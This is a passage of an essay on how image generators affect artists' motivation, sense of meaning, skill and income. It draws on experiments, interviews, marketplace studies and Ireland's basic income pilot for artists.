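When people drew by hand, scores kept rising for about two hours. With the generator, the average picture reached 53 points in 15 minutes, a score that took an hour by hand. Scores then rose slowly, and work beyond the first hour or so added almost nothing. Among people who used the full 150 minutes, the difference between the two methods was no longer statistically significant.

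People tended to stop when their last 15 minutes of work had barely improved the picture. When the improvement was 10 points smaller, they were about 3 percentage points more likely to stop. This relationship was much the same with and without the generator, so people seem to have used the same rule both times and reached the stopping point sooner with the generator.

This can leave someone with a worse picture. Suppose, for example, that an illustrator stops as soon as 15 minutes adds less than two points to the picture's score. The scores below are invented, except for the two 53s.

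| Minutes of work | Score by hand | Score with the generator |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 53 |
| 30 | 38 | 58 |
| 45 | 47 | 61 |
| 60 | 53 | 62 |
| 75 | 57 | 63 |
| 90 | 60 | 64 |
| 105 | 63 | 65 |
| 120 | 65 | 66 |
| 135 | 66 | 67 |

She stops after 135 minutes with 66 points when she works by hand, and after an hour with 62 when she uses the generator. Her score is higher with the generator at every time in the table, but she finishes with a worse picture because she stops sooner, when gaining another five points would take 75 more minutes.

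In the experiment, access to the generator cut the average working time by 24 minutes. Most people drawing by hand had worked up to the time limit, but with the generator a second large group finished after about an hour. About 77% spent less time than they had on their first picture. About 64% got a higher score and 36% a lower one, and most of those with lower scores had also spent less time. Average quality rose slightly, but the rise could easily have been due to chance.

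Chen and colleagues conclude that for the 36%, the harm to motivation outweighed the help from the tool. That is hard to know about any one person. Scores for pictures of two different scenes would differ anyway, and even in the group that never had AI, the two scores were only moderately correlated (0.43). Some of the 36% would probably have done worse the second time without a generator. "Worse motivation" is also an odd description of people who were as willing as before to trade time for quality. They may have cared just as much about the picture and correctly judged that they could barely improve it.

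The experiment measured the return on effort, not whether the work felt worth doing. An illustrator with a deadline would be glad to save the 24 minutes. Someone who draws for pleasure loses some of the drawing, and what remains has less effect on the picture. An illustrator drawing by hand can see in the second hour that her work is improving the picture. With the generator she mostly can't, and that very likely changes how the second hour feels.

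The results also depend on a 2024 tool and on the 146 participants whose recordings were usable. Chen and colleagues think the flattening is inevitable, because if excellence takes as long as before, a faster start must be followed by slower progress. But a better generator might shorten the time excellence takes. Tools that follow an artist's own sketch more closely might make her later work matter more.

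### Copying, collaborating and going back

Other researchers have asked people directly about meaning, though they mostly studied office workers. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment that Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and two colleagues published in 2026. They gave about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management two writing tasks like those in their jobs. For the first task, some wrote unaided, some used AI to work on their own ideas, and some had to copy and paste what the AI wrote. Everyone did the second task unaided.

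After the first task, people who had copied felt nearly 20% less ownership of the text than people who had written unaided. They also found the task nearly 10% less meaningful and were nearly 10% less confident they could do such work themselves. People who had used AI to work on their own ideas scored about the same as those who had written unaided.

However, the people who copied enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result, with gains of up to 29%, even though they found less meaning in the work. This bears on a difficulty with Marx's account of alienation, which was what to make of a worker who is content in a job that leaves her nothing to do. An art director who asked her illustrators only whether they enjoyed the new software could hear that they did and miss the loss of meaning.

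When everyone went back to writing unaided, the people who had copied became 21% less satisfied with their results than those who had written unaided both times. Their confidence and sense of meaning stayed low. Yin thinks copying could make people enjoy their jobs less in the long run, but the experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, so it can't show how long the effect lasts. The copiers had also been told to copy. Someone who chooses to paste text into a form she dislikes filling out may not feel that she has given anything up.

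Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in four experiments with 3,500 people, according to Braun (2025), *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*. Participants did tasks such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a subordinate's performance review. Those who used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation, which is interest in the work for its own sake, and a 20% rise in boredom. The researchers think that people felt less connected to work they didn't fully control. The second task may also simply have felt duller because the first took so little effort.

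If either explanation is right, an illustrator who uses a generator for commissions all day and draws her own comic in the evening would find that the evening's drawing suffers. Wu and colleagues advise employers to alternate between AI-assisted and unaided tasks, which is a strange remedy if people get bored at exactly that switch. But drawing your own comic is different from writing a performance review, and people who like what they do may be better protected. *Beyond Performance*, a conference poster by Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026), found that AI lowered the sense of meaning and ownership among 408 people, but that the effect was weaker for those with high job satisfaction. None of these experiments sampled artists.

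Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, studied something closer to art. They had 285 students write a story of 1,000 words unaided on one day, and another with ChatGPT on the next. The students worked with it in one of three ways:

- The AI thought of the story, outlined it, drafted it and edited it, while the student only approved or rejected the results and wasn't allowed to add ideas.
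- The student thought of the story and outlined it, and the AI did the drafting and editing.
- The student and the AI worked together from the first idea to the last edit.

Students who could only approve or reject were less satisfied than the others. Raters also found their stories less interesting than the stories those students had written unaided, and the average rating fell from 4.96 to 4.72 on a seven-point scale. This arrangement put better writers at a particular disadvantage. All three ways of working took about the same time, so students who kept control of the ideas did not take longer.

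Students who gave up the drafting but kept the ideas seem to have been fairly content. This is some evidence against Ruskin's view that separating the idea from the making would harm the person who only thinks. But these students wrote for course credit, and many of them may never have cared about choosing sentences. A novelist who had spent ten years learning to choose them might answer differently. The experiment also used ChatGPT 3.5, an old model by 2026, and its stories may have been less satisfying than a newer model's.

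### Keeping the sketch or the face

A single rating of meaning can hide opposite changes. Montefiore, Formosa and colleagues (2026), in *The impacts of Generative AI on the meaningfulness of creative work*, separate five sources of meaning in a creative job:

- task integrity, which is doing a whole piece of work instead of a fragment;
- skill cultivation;
- task significance, or how much the work matters to others;
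- autonomy;
- belongingness.

They expect generative AI to let more people do creative work and to let one person combine tasks that used to be separate, but also to erode skills and autonomy and isolate workers. They argue that a change in one of the five can cause or offset changes in the others. An illustrator who does less of each picture might accept that if she also gets to write the story.

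Artists have been deciding which parts of a picture to leave to AI. For *Where Does the Human End?* (2026), Meng, Chen and colleagues interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters, 11 of them professionals at the start, every year from 2021 to 2025, although a few dropped out. In 2022, many of the painters called AI pictures worthless. By 2024, several were using generators for backgrounds, colour references or rough sketches to show clients, and by 2025, some had decided which parts they would not use AI for.

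One hobbyist always draws the sketch by hand, lets the AI lay in the base colours, then corrects whatever looks wrong and finishes the details. The hobbyist called this "the only way I feel like the drawing is still mine". A professional uses AI for backgrounds and sometimes for the rough layout, but never for a character's face, and said that letting the AI design the face would feel like "approving someone else's work instead of drawing".

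On Cao's account, a work is a person's own if her reasons shape how it develops, no matter how many steps she carries out by hand. Having the first idea isn't enough, and neither is having the final say, because someone can type many prompts and still only choose from what the system produces. Her reasons may change as she works, but she has to be able to act on them and steer the picture away from where the software tends to take it.

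By this standard, the hobbyist's sketch counts if it governs what comes after it. If the AI's colours move the light to the other side of the street and the painter accepts the change, that part of the picture is no longer the painter's, however much detail the painter adds on top. Cao also warns about software that learns a person's tastes. It may register that she has liked blue but not her reason for using it in this picture, and if it keeps offering her blue, she may find it harder to leave her old style behind.

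Cao's standard is useful for deciding whether a picture is an illustrator's own, but she may meet all its conditions by firmly directing a generator and still miss the feeling of the pencil. The painter who keeps the faces seems to care about both authorship and drawing, because the face shows the character's personality and is also the part the painter wants to draw.

### Skill and the painter who didn't know where he fitted

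The hobbyist gave the colouring to the AI because the work always got stuck there. By Morris's test, that was a sensible job for a machine. The painter loses practice in colouring, which matters little if drawing is the part the painter loves. The loss matters more for a beginner, who may hand over the colouring before finding out whether she would come to enjoy it.

An artist's skill can also matter less to the result, even if the artist keeps it. In the experiment with the Chinese illustrators, people who drew better the first time tended to draw better the second time if they worked without AI both times, with a correlation of 0.43 between the two scores. Among those who switched to the generator, the correlation was 0.13, too weak to distinguish from chance. The weakest illustrators also seemed to gain most from the tool, although this difference was uncertain. People who have always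 drawn badly may welcome the change, but those who spent years getting good have lost much of their advantage.

One of the painters in the interviews, a design student, described this loss in 2025. He had been among the angriest about AI pictures in 2022. Now he said that a tool could do most of what he had spent years practising, such as composition, colour and line, in fifteen seconds. He said he wasn't even angry, and added, "I just don't know where I fit." He wasn't a professional painter, so he had no commissions to lose, though he may well have been hoping for some.

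*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper about the same painters, quotes him that same year as saying "I have no meaning anymore", because AI could do everything. Both papers translate the interviews from Mandarin, and their versions of several quotations differ considerably, so the gist is more reliable than the exact words. He clearly felt replaceable, but it is less clear whether he thought drawing was pointless or only that he no longer had anything special to offer.

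The earlier paper also includes a yearly questionnaire, and its results are much more positive. Painters rated their overall attitude to using generative AI in creative work from 0 to 10. The average dropped from 2.2 in 2021 to 1.2 in 2022, then rose to 8.1 in 2024 and fell to 7.6 in 2025. Among eight painters with complete records, professionals averaged close to 8 in 2025 and hobbyists around 6.

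A painter can think AI is a very good tool for making pictures and still feel that it has taken something from her, so this does not show that artists simply got over their fears. The professionals had deadlines and colleagues who already used AI, which gave them more reason to value its speed. One of them said in 2024 that AI could finish in a minute what took ten days to draw, and that the hand-drawn version still looked better, "but that doesn't matter". By 2025, six of the fourteen painters still available for interview in the later paper complained that AI pictures had become monotonous, including some who had earlier admired them.

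### Who decides

Those painters had mostly adapted to the software, but a survey of artists elsewhere found almost all of them hostile to it. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professional visual artists, more than half of them in the United States, between October 2025 and January 2026. About 99% disliked generative AI, 92% of them strongly, and 85% never used it in their work.

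Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may over-represent strong and negative views. Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator, asked artists in his social network to share a sign-up form on sites like Bluesky, Discord and Instagram, which brought in 343 of the participants. The others came through a convention or through artists he trusted. The online recruits had to show evidence of their profession, such as a portfolio, so the survey did reach working artists. But nobody was paid for answering, and artists who were angry about AI had more reason to take part.

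Artists who agree to test AI software are a different group. In the Chinese experiment, about four in five participants had used an image generator before it began. *ORIBA* (2025), a study of a chatbot that plays characters artists have invented, found mostly positive attitudes toward text generators and divided ones toward image generators. One of its artists said he had never hated AI and that his work was too complex for it to help with. We can't estimate from either kind of study what share of all artists dislike AI, but they do show that many professionals strongly object to it and that others use it without much distress.

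The survey is more informative about how much choice artists have over using AI. About a third of their clients and bosses encouraged it, a third discouraged it and a third did neither. Freelancers' clients were more likely to discourage it, because of concerns about copyright, quality or reputation, while the employers of staff artists were more likely to push it. One animator said AI was so strongly encouraged "that it feels mandatory".

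Artists who refuse to use AI still have to deal with it at work. About 45% of respondents saw AI-generated images in their work every day, and some had to develop pictures that a client had generated. One graphic designer had stopped updating Photoshop to avoid its new AI features but still had to keep turning others off. A third of respondents said that employers or clients now expected work sooner, while almost nobody had been given more time.

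Using the machine may not leave an artist with more free time either. One of the Chinese painters used to make one concept drawing a week, which the company considered fast, and by 2025 could make three or four a day with AI. Clients then asked for more options and more rounds of changes, reasoning that the painter was fast anyway. In the experiment, an illustrator who finished after an hour could go home, but at work she may be given three more pictures. Lee and colleagues' result for people who worked on their own ideas with AI is therefore only partly reassuring, because working that way takes more thought than copying, and an artist with four drawings due by evening may not have time for it.

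Artists also face pressure not to use AI. A scientific illustrator in the survey said that art directors would immediately blacklist anyone they caught using it, and another artist said that most conventions ban it from the areas where artists sell their work. An artist who would like to try a generator for her backgrounds can lose her standing with colleagues if she does. That is also a loss of autonomy, although few people who complain about AI would count it as one.

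### Reasons to refuse

An artist might refuse to use a generator because drawing is more fun, but many refuse for reasons that involve other people. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States in the spring of 2024, whose work ranged from fan fiction to ceramics. Six of the 15 felt neutral about generative AI or liked it, but only one used it more than rarely. Only one lived mainly from art, so fear of losing commissions can't be the main reason most of this group avoided it.

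Several artists had made art to give away. A potter gives pieces to friends to remind them that the potter loves them. A man who crochets gives his work to his friends, partly because American men don't usually learn to show that they care about one another. A generated picture could be a good present, but it wouldn't mean quite the same thing to a friend, because part of the meaning comes from the hours someone spent making the present. These gifts involve two of the five sources of meaning, significance and belonging, and a better generator wouldn't help with either.

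A game developer in the group spoke of the "inherent joy in art of facing a problem" and finding your own solution. She thought this explained why developers were less tempted by AI than the executives who wanted to employ fewer of them. A developer may have taken the job because she enjoys solving the problems that an executive just wants solved.

The artists' most common complaint was that companies had trained generators on people's work without asking. One fan artist compared this to tracing another person's drawing without permission, which fan artists condemn. They don't condemn drawing over a "base", a template published for that purpose. Both may produce pictures equally similar to the original, so the distinction depends on whether the original artist agreed. The same fan artist thought a generator trained only on work used with consent would be more ethical.

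If meaningful work is work that a person has good reason to find worth doing, then consent bears on meaning. An artist who believes that a tool exploits her friends has a reason not to find work made with it worth doing, and a good one if the belief is true. One writer and embroiderer who had once asked a chatbot to explain a technical idea felt that this was almost a betrayal of her values. Even if she found using an image generator more absorbing than embroidery, she would still have reason to regret it.

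Refusing to use AI has drawbacks too, and it can still change how an artist works. The potter no longer puts any work online, for fear that companies will use it to train AI, and shows it only in person. Illustrators in the survey by Jiang and colleagues worried about being falsely accused of using AI, and one now records herself making most of her pieces to prove that she didn't use it.

The argument over refusal has also damaged friendships. The hobbyist who always draws the sketch by hand has some friends who think real artists must reject AI completely and others who post AI drafts every day. Another of the Chinese painters muted three or four group chats in which people showed off generated pictures in the morning and complained about AI ruining the industry in the afternoon. The painter was tired of both sides and "just wanted to draw [their] own things". Artists usually draw alone,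 so these groups probably provided much of their contact with colleagues.

### The generator as a medium

The best case for working with a generator comes from artists who want something from it that they couldn't get by drawing. Paul Freeman, the photocopier artist, used a generator to extend his scene of giant insects in Calgary, but not to avoid the work of drawing. He looked at what the machine had done, decided what to keep and worked out where the scene should go next.

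We would learn little about a project like this from the quality curve. It flattened for the illustrators partly because they had a passage to illustrate and judges to satisfy, which limited how much the picture could improve. Someone who changes her mind about what she is making can have more to do after the first hour than before it. Cao allows for this, since on his account an artist's reasons may form while she works with the system, as long as they then affect the picture. Freeman kept the odd results because he liked them, and each one he kept changed what could come next.

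The queer artists whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed also saw some potential here, particularly in image models that produce surreal pictures. They had a practical reason to prefer strange results, since an obviously odd picture doesn't take work from an illustrator. But this is the weakest part of the defence, because Cross expected such oddities to disappear as generators improved. Photocopiers changed slowly enough for Freeman to get to know them over decades, whereas a company can replace an image model within months, and an artist who has learned its quirks may have to start again.

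The two machines also differ ethically. A photocopier adds its own smears and distortions to whatever someone puts on the glass, while a generator draws on the work of a huge number of artists. Collage, Freeman's earlier method, usually borrows other people's pictures too, but someone who cuts up magazines knows which pictures she has used and could name their makers. A person using a generator usually can't, even if she wants to give them credit.

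The embroiderer who regretted using a chatbot didn't object to sewing machines. Machine embroidery is often faster and cheaper, but she accepts it as another way of making a piece because people who use the machine don't try to pass off the result as handwork. Generated pictures could gain the same acceptance if their makers were open about them. That acceptance would help an artist like Freeman, who never hid what he was using, more than an illustrator whose client wants the picture to look hand-drawn.

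## Income and the chance to keep practising

An illustrator whose client wants a hand-drawn look can still draw the picture by hand if someone pays for the two days it takes. Drawing may mean as much to her as ever, but she may still have to give most of it up to earn a living another way.

### Cost disease

In *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966), the economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why this happens to artists. A Beethoven string quartet takes four players about half an hour, as it did when he wrote it. Nobody can save labour by using three players or playing twice as fast.

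Suppose an hour of factory work makes 10 mugs and musicians earn the same wage as factory workers. If the factory's productivity grows by 2% a year, an hour of work makes 20 mugs after about 35 years, and wages can buy twice as many mugs. A quartet has to match those wages or its players will leave for the factory, but a concert still takes them as long to play. A concert that once cost as much as 100 mugs now costs as much as 200, an effect economists call cost disease.

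Cost disease is milder than its name suggests. Listeners' wages have doubled too, so they work as many hours to buy a ticket as they did before. Concerts look expensive only in comparison with mugs. But people compare prices, and performers have often kept tickets affordable by accepting less than they could earn elsewhere.

Drawing a night market still takes the illustrator two days, so her relative cost rises as the quartet's does. But a generated picture can replace hers, whereas a mug can't replace a concert. If she raises her fee to keep up with other people's wages, the art director has more reason to use the generator. If she doesn't, she gives up more in wages elsewhere for each day she draws. If AI raised productivity growth in the rest of the economy to 4% a year, her relative cost would double in 18 years instead of 35.

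Human work could also become more valuable because it is scarce. If machines make most things cheaper, people have more money left for whatever machines can't supply. In *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, Makridis (2026) points out that proof of human origin would then be worth money. But the price rises only if buyers want the human version and can recognise it, which favours a live quartet or a known painter over an unnamed illustrator. Even when prices are high, there can be very few working artists, as with painted miniatures today.

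### A marketplace before and after AI images

The most detailed evidence on sales comes from a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license. In December 2022, the platform announced that artists could sell AI-generated images if they labelled them. It did not allow AI-generated images that showed real brands, because of legal worries.

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) used the brand pictures as a comparison. They collected about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists under 1,841 search terms, 395 of them brands such as Starbucks. They measured how much more things changed under ordinary terms such as "tennis ball" than under the brands. A slump in advertising, for instance, should affect both groups and so cancel out.

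*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) provides updated estimates. In the table below, 100 is the level each quantity would have reached without AI images.

| | Without AI images | With AI images |
|---|---|---|
| Artists selling human-made images | 100 | 71 |
| New human-made images | 100 | 85 |
| Sales of human-made images | 100 | 72 |
| Sales of all images | 100 | 182 |

Buyers bought about 110 AI images for every 72 human-made ones. The number of human artists and the number of human-made images sold fell by almost the same proportion, so the artists who stayed sold about as much each as before, but they each made about a fifth more pictures to do so. These ratios are rough because the study estimated each figure separately, and its 2025 version put the fall in human artists at 23% and the rise in total sales at only 39%.

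Some of the missing artists may have switched to generators instead of leaving. Others may have moved from tennis balls to brand pictures, which would make the fall look bigger than it was. Still, a loss of roughly a quarter of the human artists is large for a period that ended only about a year after the policy changed.

The platform charges the same for every image, so a human artist can't charge more for one she drew herself. In Goldberg and Lam's example, a buyer pays $30 a month for ten images and the artist gets $1 for each. Human artists responded to the competition by moving into niches, but that may not protect them for long, because AI images took over small niche markets most completely. Human artists did better in pictures of people, for which sellers need a signed release from the person shown.

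Some of the lost work was probably dull, like the handshake drawings, and artists will miss it mainly for the money.

### Uploads and commissions

Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime-style pictures and comics, has more people who draw because they love it. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied what happened there after NovelAI, an American subscription service for AI-assisted writing, added an image generator on 3 October 2022. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of comics were, because the software had trouble keeping a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next. The researchers therefore used comic artists as a comparison group.

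Fewer than 0.5% of the people already posting on the site took up AI. Among the rest, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The fall was 14.3% among illustrators who linked to commercial sites, for instance to sell subscriptions, and steepest among the 1% who posted most. Illustrations also got fewer bookmarks. Illustrators who mainly drew characters from a franchise that attracted many AI pictures cut back more than others, which suggests that competition, and not only a general dislike of AI, discouraged them.

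Posting less doesn't necessarily mean drawing less, since some of these people may have kept their pictures private so they wouldn't be used as training data. But the result is worrying even for unpaid artists, because fewer bookmarks mean less attention as well as fewer customers. The fall may also be larger than the comparison suggests, because AI affected comic artists a little too.

Studies of general freelance sites also found losses. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that after ChatGPT came out, freelance writers and editors on Upwork got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less, even if they had strong records. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) found that advertisements for image-making jobs fell by 17% after image generators appeared, compared with jobs that rely on manual skills. But according to Plagiarism Today's *Does AI Replace Human Creators?* (2024), growth in these advertisements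 had peaked before the tools arrived. Some of the fall may therefore have been due to the end of a pandemic boom, unless that would have slowed manual jobs just as much.

*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang et al., 2023) found that average prices on a Chinese art-commissioning platform fell after generators appeared, but orders and total revenue rose, and established human creators were among those who gained. The lower prices seem to have attracted private customers, much as cheap photographs did in Marseille. But an illustrator whose fee halves must make twice as many pictures to earn the same, so she has to draw faster or let the software do some of the work. The study also dates from 2023, when clients had little experience of making pictures themselves.

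### Losses so far and losses expected

Surveys cover more trades than these studies, but news reports about them often mix what has already happened with what people fear. The Freelance League of Japan's online survey drew 24,991 responses, more than half of them from illustrators, according to Automaton's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”*. While 88.6% saw generative AI as a threat to their livelihood, 12% reported that they had lost income to it, and 2.7% had lost more than half their income, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. In spring 2026, the newspaper Nikkei and a freelancers' association surveyed about 300 Japanese visual creators and found that 22% had earned less in the past year because of AI. The main reason was fewer orders from companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*.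 Because the two samples are so different, the higher figure may not mean that income losses had become more common.

In Britain, Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge published a survey of 258 novelists in November 2025. About 39% said that generative AI had already reduced their income, 85% expected it to do so in future, and 51% thought it was likely to replace their work entirely. Part of the loss so far came from other work that had supported their novel writing. A novelist who loses three days a week of brochure work may no longer have time to write novels, even if nobody has replaced them. Translators were among the first to report losses. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had lost work to generative AI.

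The most quoted figure on musicians' income is a UNESCO projection that music creators' revenues could fall by 24% by 2028, reported in UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026). Nobody has measured a loss of that size yet.

Reported losses are also partly guesses, because an illustrator who gets fewer calls usually can't tell whether the art director has bought an image generator, lost her budget or found someone cheaper. Changes in her fee are easier to see. In Gans's model, a job that loses some of its meaning has to pay more, but the Japanese freelancers who had lost income said clients asked for lower fees and shorter deadlines, often while requiring them to use AI.

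### Small jobs for beginners

Many artists learn their trade on small jobs. A young illustrator draws pictures for a trade magazine, and an animator starts by filling in the frames between someone else's key drawings. The pay is poor, but an editor sends the picture back and says what is wrong with it, usually more bluntly than an evening class would. These are also the jobs a client can most safely give to an AI generator, because a bad result hardly matters.

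Outside the arts, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment had fallen among young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, but not among older workers in the same occupations. Meng and colleagues cite an earlier study of artists, which found that clients had used the speed of AI to push fees down, and that this hurt freelancers and people early in their careers most.

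The marketplace data fit this pattern less clearly. The average quality of human-made stock images rose by 2% after AI arrived, which Goldberg takes as a sign that the weaker artists had left. Many of them were probably beginners, so the improvement may have meant that fewer people were learning. On Pixiv, however, the most prolific illustrators cut back most, and on Upwork the best freelancers did no better than others. These studies don't show that beginners have suffered most, though there are good reasons to expect it.

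If beginners' jobs disappear, the effects will take time to show. People who learned before 2022 can keep doing good work for another thirty years, and a magazine that hires only experienced illustrators will look much the same. A shortage of skilled illustrators would appear when these people retire. By then image generators might do the work anyway, but fewer people would have had the chance to get good at drawing.

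### Most artists have another job

Someone could reply that most artists never lived from their art, so machines can take artists' jobs without making their work less meaningful. Wallace Stevens, one of the great American poets, spent his career at an insurance company in Hartford. According to RTÉ's *Minister publishes latest report on Basic Income for the Arts*, only 22% of Irish arts workers who had qualified for a government scheme but weren't receiving its payments could support themselves from arts work alone. An illustrator who loses her commissions to a generator is in the position most poets have always been in, and few people think writing poetry is pointless.

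This is a good reply to anyone who takes falling fees as proof that art has lost its meaning, but it is less helpful to an illustrator who has lost her career. Scripter discusses a general form of the reply in his 2026 paper on the years of transition, when machines have taken some people's jobs but most people still work. He accepts that people can live meaningful lives without paid work, and that work matters so much to us partly because our society is organised around it. But a person who loses her job this year still lives in that society, where many people will see her as a failure and she may come to agree with them.

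Scripter also argues that meaning builds up over years, as someone makes commitments and comes to think of herself as an illustrator, and that she can't move it to another activity just by deciding to. Gardening may be as worthwhile as drawing and still mean little to her. He cites a newspaper report on people in publishing, music and advertising whose careers were collapsing in their fifties, partly because of AI. They had lost work they had trained for and built their identities around.

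This explains why an illustrator may go on grieving after a friend has suggested better ways to spend her time. The explanation doesn't apply to a child who will never expect to be paid for drawing, and Scripter notes that future generations may have nothing to lament. It fits truck drivers, another of his examples, better than it fits artists. A driver whose company buys self-driving trucks can't easily keep hauling freight for pleasure, but an illustrator who loses her career can still draw, and so keeps some of the activity it was built on.

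How much an artist can practise after losing paid work depends on her spare time. If she used to draw 30 hours a week and now has six, she needs twenty years to do as much drawing as she once did in four. She will also be drawing in the evenings, tired from other work. This matters less in some arts than in others. Wallace Stevens composed many of his poems while walking to the office, but nobody can make an animated film that way, and a professional quartet needs four people who are free to rehearse on the same mornings. Without paid work, people would go on making art, but they would make less of the kind that needs long, unbroken hours, and fewer of them would become as good as they could have.

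### Were artists robbed?

In a 2023 open letter to publishers, the American illustrator and writer Molly Crabapple called AI companies' training of image generators on artists' work "effectively the greatest art heist in history".

This complaint differs from Baumol and Bowen's. Their musicians fell behind because factories improved, not because anyone had taken something from them. The miniaturists lost their sitters to the camera, which was developed without using their paintings. But image generators were trained on pictures that illustrators had made, and the marketplace study suggests that generated pictures then took sales from the people who make similar work. An illustrator may find it harder to accept losing her living if her own portfolio helped cause the loss.

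If Crabapple is right, artists are owed money, and sympathy or retraining is no substitute. Her claim depends on whether a company may train a model on published pictures without permission, which American courts have not settled. Goldberg and Lam's results are relevant because courts consider whether the new use harms the market for the original works.

Even a large settlement might not pay for much drawing time. By one estimate, Midjourney trained on more than 100 million images. If the company had to pay $100 million in compensation, that would be less than a dollar per picture. An illustrator with 500 pictures online would get a single payment of less than $500, which might cover the cost of selling at one night market.

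### What Irish artists did with €325 a week

The basic income Dean suggests would free artists from having to sell their work and would pay for far more drawing. Morris thought that only a revolution could free makers from the market, but the Irish government tried a basic income, awarded by lottery. From August 2022 to February 2026, its Basic Income for the Arts paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and arts workers. It picked them at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants, according to *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* (Baker, 2026). A control group of about 1,000 others received a small fee to answer the same surveys. Because the recipients were chosen at random, later differences between the groups are probably due to the payments.

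After one year, artists receiving Ireland's basic income were spending almost 8 hours a week more on their creative practice than the control group, and 3.5 of those hours went on making work, according to Social Justice Ireland's *Basic Income for Artists*. After two years the gap was 11 hours a week, according to *Basic Income for the Arts*, from Ireland's Department of Culture, Communications and Sport. That is about 570 hours a year, or more than three months of full-time work. Much of the extra time in the first year was not spent directly on making work. A dancer quoted in Maroutsis's *The Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland* (2025) valued being able to think about her work and read.

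Recipients were also 14 percentage points more likely than the control group to have completed new work in the previous six months, according to the magazine Big Issue. They were less likely to suffer from anxiety or depression, and rated their satisfaction with life at 7 out of 10, compared with 6 in the control group. About 31% could support themselves from arts work alone, compared with 22% of the control group. The payments made no difference to the price of commissions, so there is no sign that recipients used their secure income to undercut other artists.

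If effort were only a burden, as the textbook theory assumes, people with a secure income should have worked less. They did spend less time on other jobs, but they spent more on art. The same thing happened in New York State, where a programme gave 2,400 artists $1,000 a month for 18 months. *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model* (2026) compares them with similar artists outside the programme. Recipients spent 3.9 more hours a week on art and 2.4 fewer on other work. Their earnings from both fell, which suggests they used some of the payments to make art that paid little or nothing.

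In Ireland, by contrast, recipients' income from art rose by more than €500 a month on average, according to the cost-benefit study described in the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over 100 million*. The pilot's net cost was just under €72 million. Big Issue misread the study when it reported that artists returned €1.39 in taxes and revenue for every €1 spent. Most of the benefit, almost €80 million, was the researchers' estimate of what better psychological wellbeing is worth, not money the government got back.

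The results rely largely on what recipients said about themselves, and those who hoped the scheme would continue had a reason to sound busy and happy. The trial also can't show what artists would do if nobody wanted their work, because recipients still had clients and audiences, and many were earning more from them. It does show that a lack of money had been keeping working artists from their practice, and that they went back to it when they could afford to.

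In October 2025 the government announced a permanent scheme with 2,000 places at the same rate. More than 10,000 people applied before the deadline in May 2026, but by early December the government had selected only 1,247, according to Baker. Some of the others will wait until 2027, and rejected applicants complain that the process lacked transparency (The Irish Times, 2026, *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding*). The 2027 budget includes €34.4 million for a full year of payments (Casey, 2026, *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027*).

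The scheme is permanent, but each artist's place lasts three years, after which a different 2,000 people receive the places. Three years is long enough to finish a novel or an album. An illustrator who needs ten years to get good would need other income for the remaining seven, while competing with image generators that will probably have improved.
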